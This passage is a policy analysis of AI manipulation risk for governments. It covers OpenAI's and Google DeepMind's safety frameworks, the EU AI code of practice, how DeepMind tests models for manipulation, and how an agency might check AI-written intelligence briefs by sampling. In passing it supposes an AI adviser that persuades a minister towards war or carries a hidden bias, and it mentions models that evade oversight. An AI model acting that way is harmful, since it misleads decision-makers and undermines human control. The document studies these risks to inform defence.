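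Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, quoted in Fortune (2025), thought OpenAI might now regard persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. There is some sense in this, since public opinion usually shifts slowly and other people can argue back. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but says this does not excuse the company. His objection seems strongest for advice to governments. If an AI system persuaded a minister to start a war, thousands of people could die before anyone had time to argue back.

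The replacement measures also work better against some routes of influence than others. OpenAI's investigations exposed Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines, and a limit on lobbying covers a company that uses ChatGPT to write to a minister. Neither measure does much about bias in the minister's own AI adviser.

Harmful manipulation has since reappeared in OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, as one of four risk tiers alongside cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names the same four risks, so regulation is probably why it reappeared. OpenAI also said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, but the reason was a model's hacking ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face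 breach*.

The EU code is unusually relevant to governments because its description of harmful manipulation includes targeting high-stakes decision-makers as well as large populations. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess this risk for their most advanced models and decide in advance how much of it is acceptable. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code, while Meta refused. The code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A system built only for an intelligence agency would therefore fall outside the Act.

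Google did the opposite of OpenAI and added a manipulation threshold to its framework in September 2025. In the April 2026 version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes contexts, reasonably resulting in additional severe harm. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

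Google DeepMind (2026) describes how it tests whether AI models manipulate people. Researchers measure participants' attitudes, then randomly assign them to one of three groups. One group doesn't use AI, and the other two use a model, which the researchers steer more explicitly in one group than in the other. The researchers then measure participants' attitudes again, as well as their behaviour. This gives much better evidence than asking a model whether it is manipulative, though the participants are not ministers, who may respond differently.

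If a model reached the threshold, the framework would require Google to reduce the risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model outside the company. It recommends only moderate protection against theft of the model, because the harm would develop fairly slowly and society could defend itself.

The assessment can also consider whether equally capable models with few safeguards are already public. If they are, this is a reasonable argument for one company to release its model, since withholding it would protect nobody. But small open models can already be trained to persuade as well as much larger ones, so every company could make the same argument.

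The threshold also covers only misuse by people. A separate level covers models that could evade oversight and undermine human control. An AI adviser with an unintended bias towards recommending force, but no tendency to evade oversight, might not reach either level.

### The price of checking

All this checking could do more harm than good. The analysts who used an agent in the Anthropic trial were faster and made fewer serious errors, even if differences in experience explain part of that. An agency whose rules make AI too tiresome to use might lose these gains and still make human errors like those of 1973. Checking could also delay a correct warning until after the attack.

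Reading everything that AI agents produce is already unrealistic. Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic, in a study of its own staff, estimated that even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read their agents' output.

An agency could instead read a random sample closely. Suppose it produces 1,000 briefs a month, 1% of them are slanted, and reviewers compare 5% with the raw reports. They have about a 40% chance of examining at least one slanted brief in the first month, and a 95% chance within six months. That might be enough to catch a persistent slant, provided the reviewers recognise it. But a single slanted brief, written for a minister deciding whether to send troops, would have a 95% chance of being left out of the sample. Few briefs inform decisions like that, so the agency could check every one.
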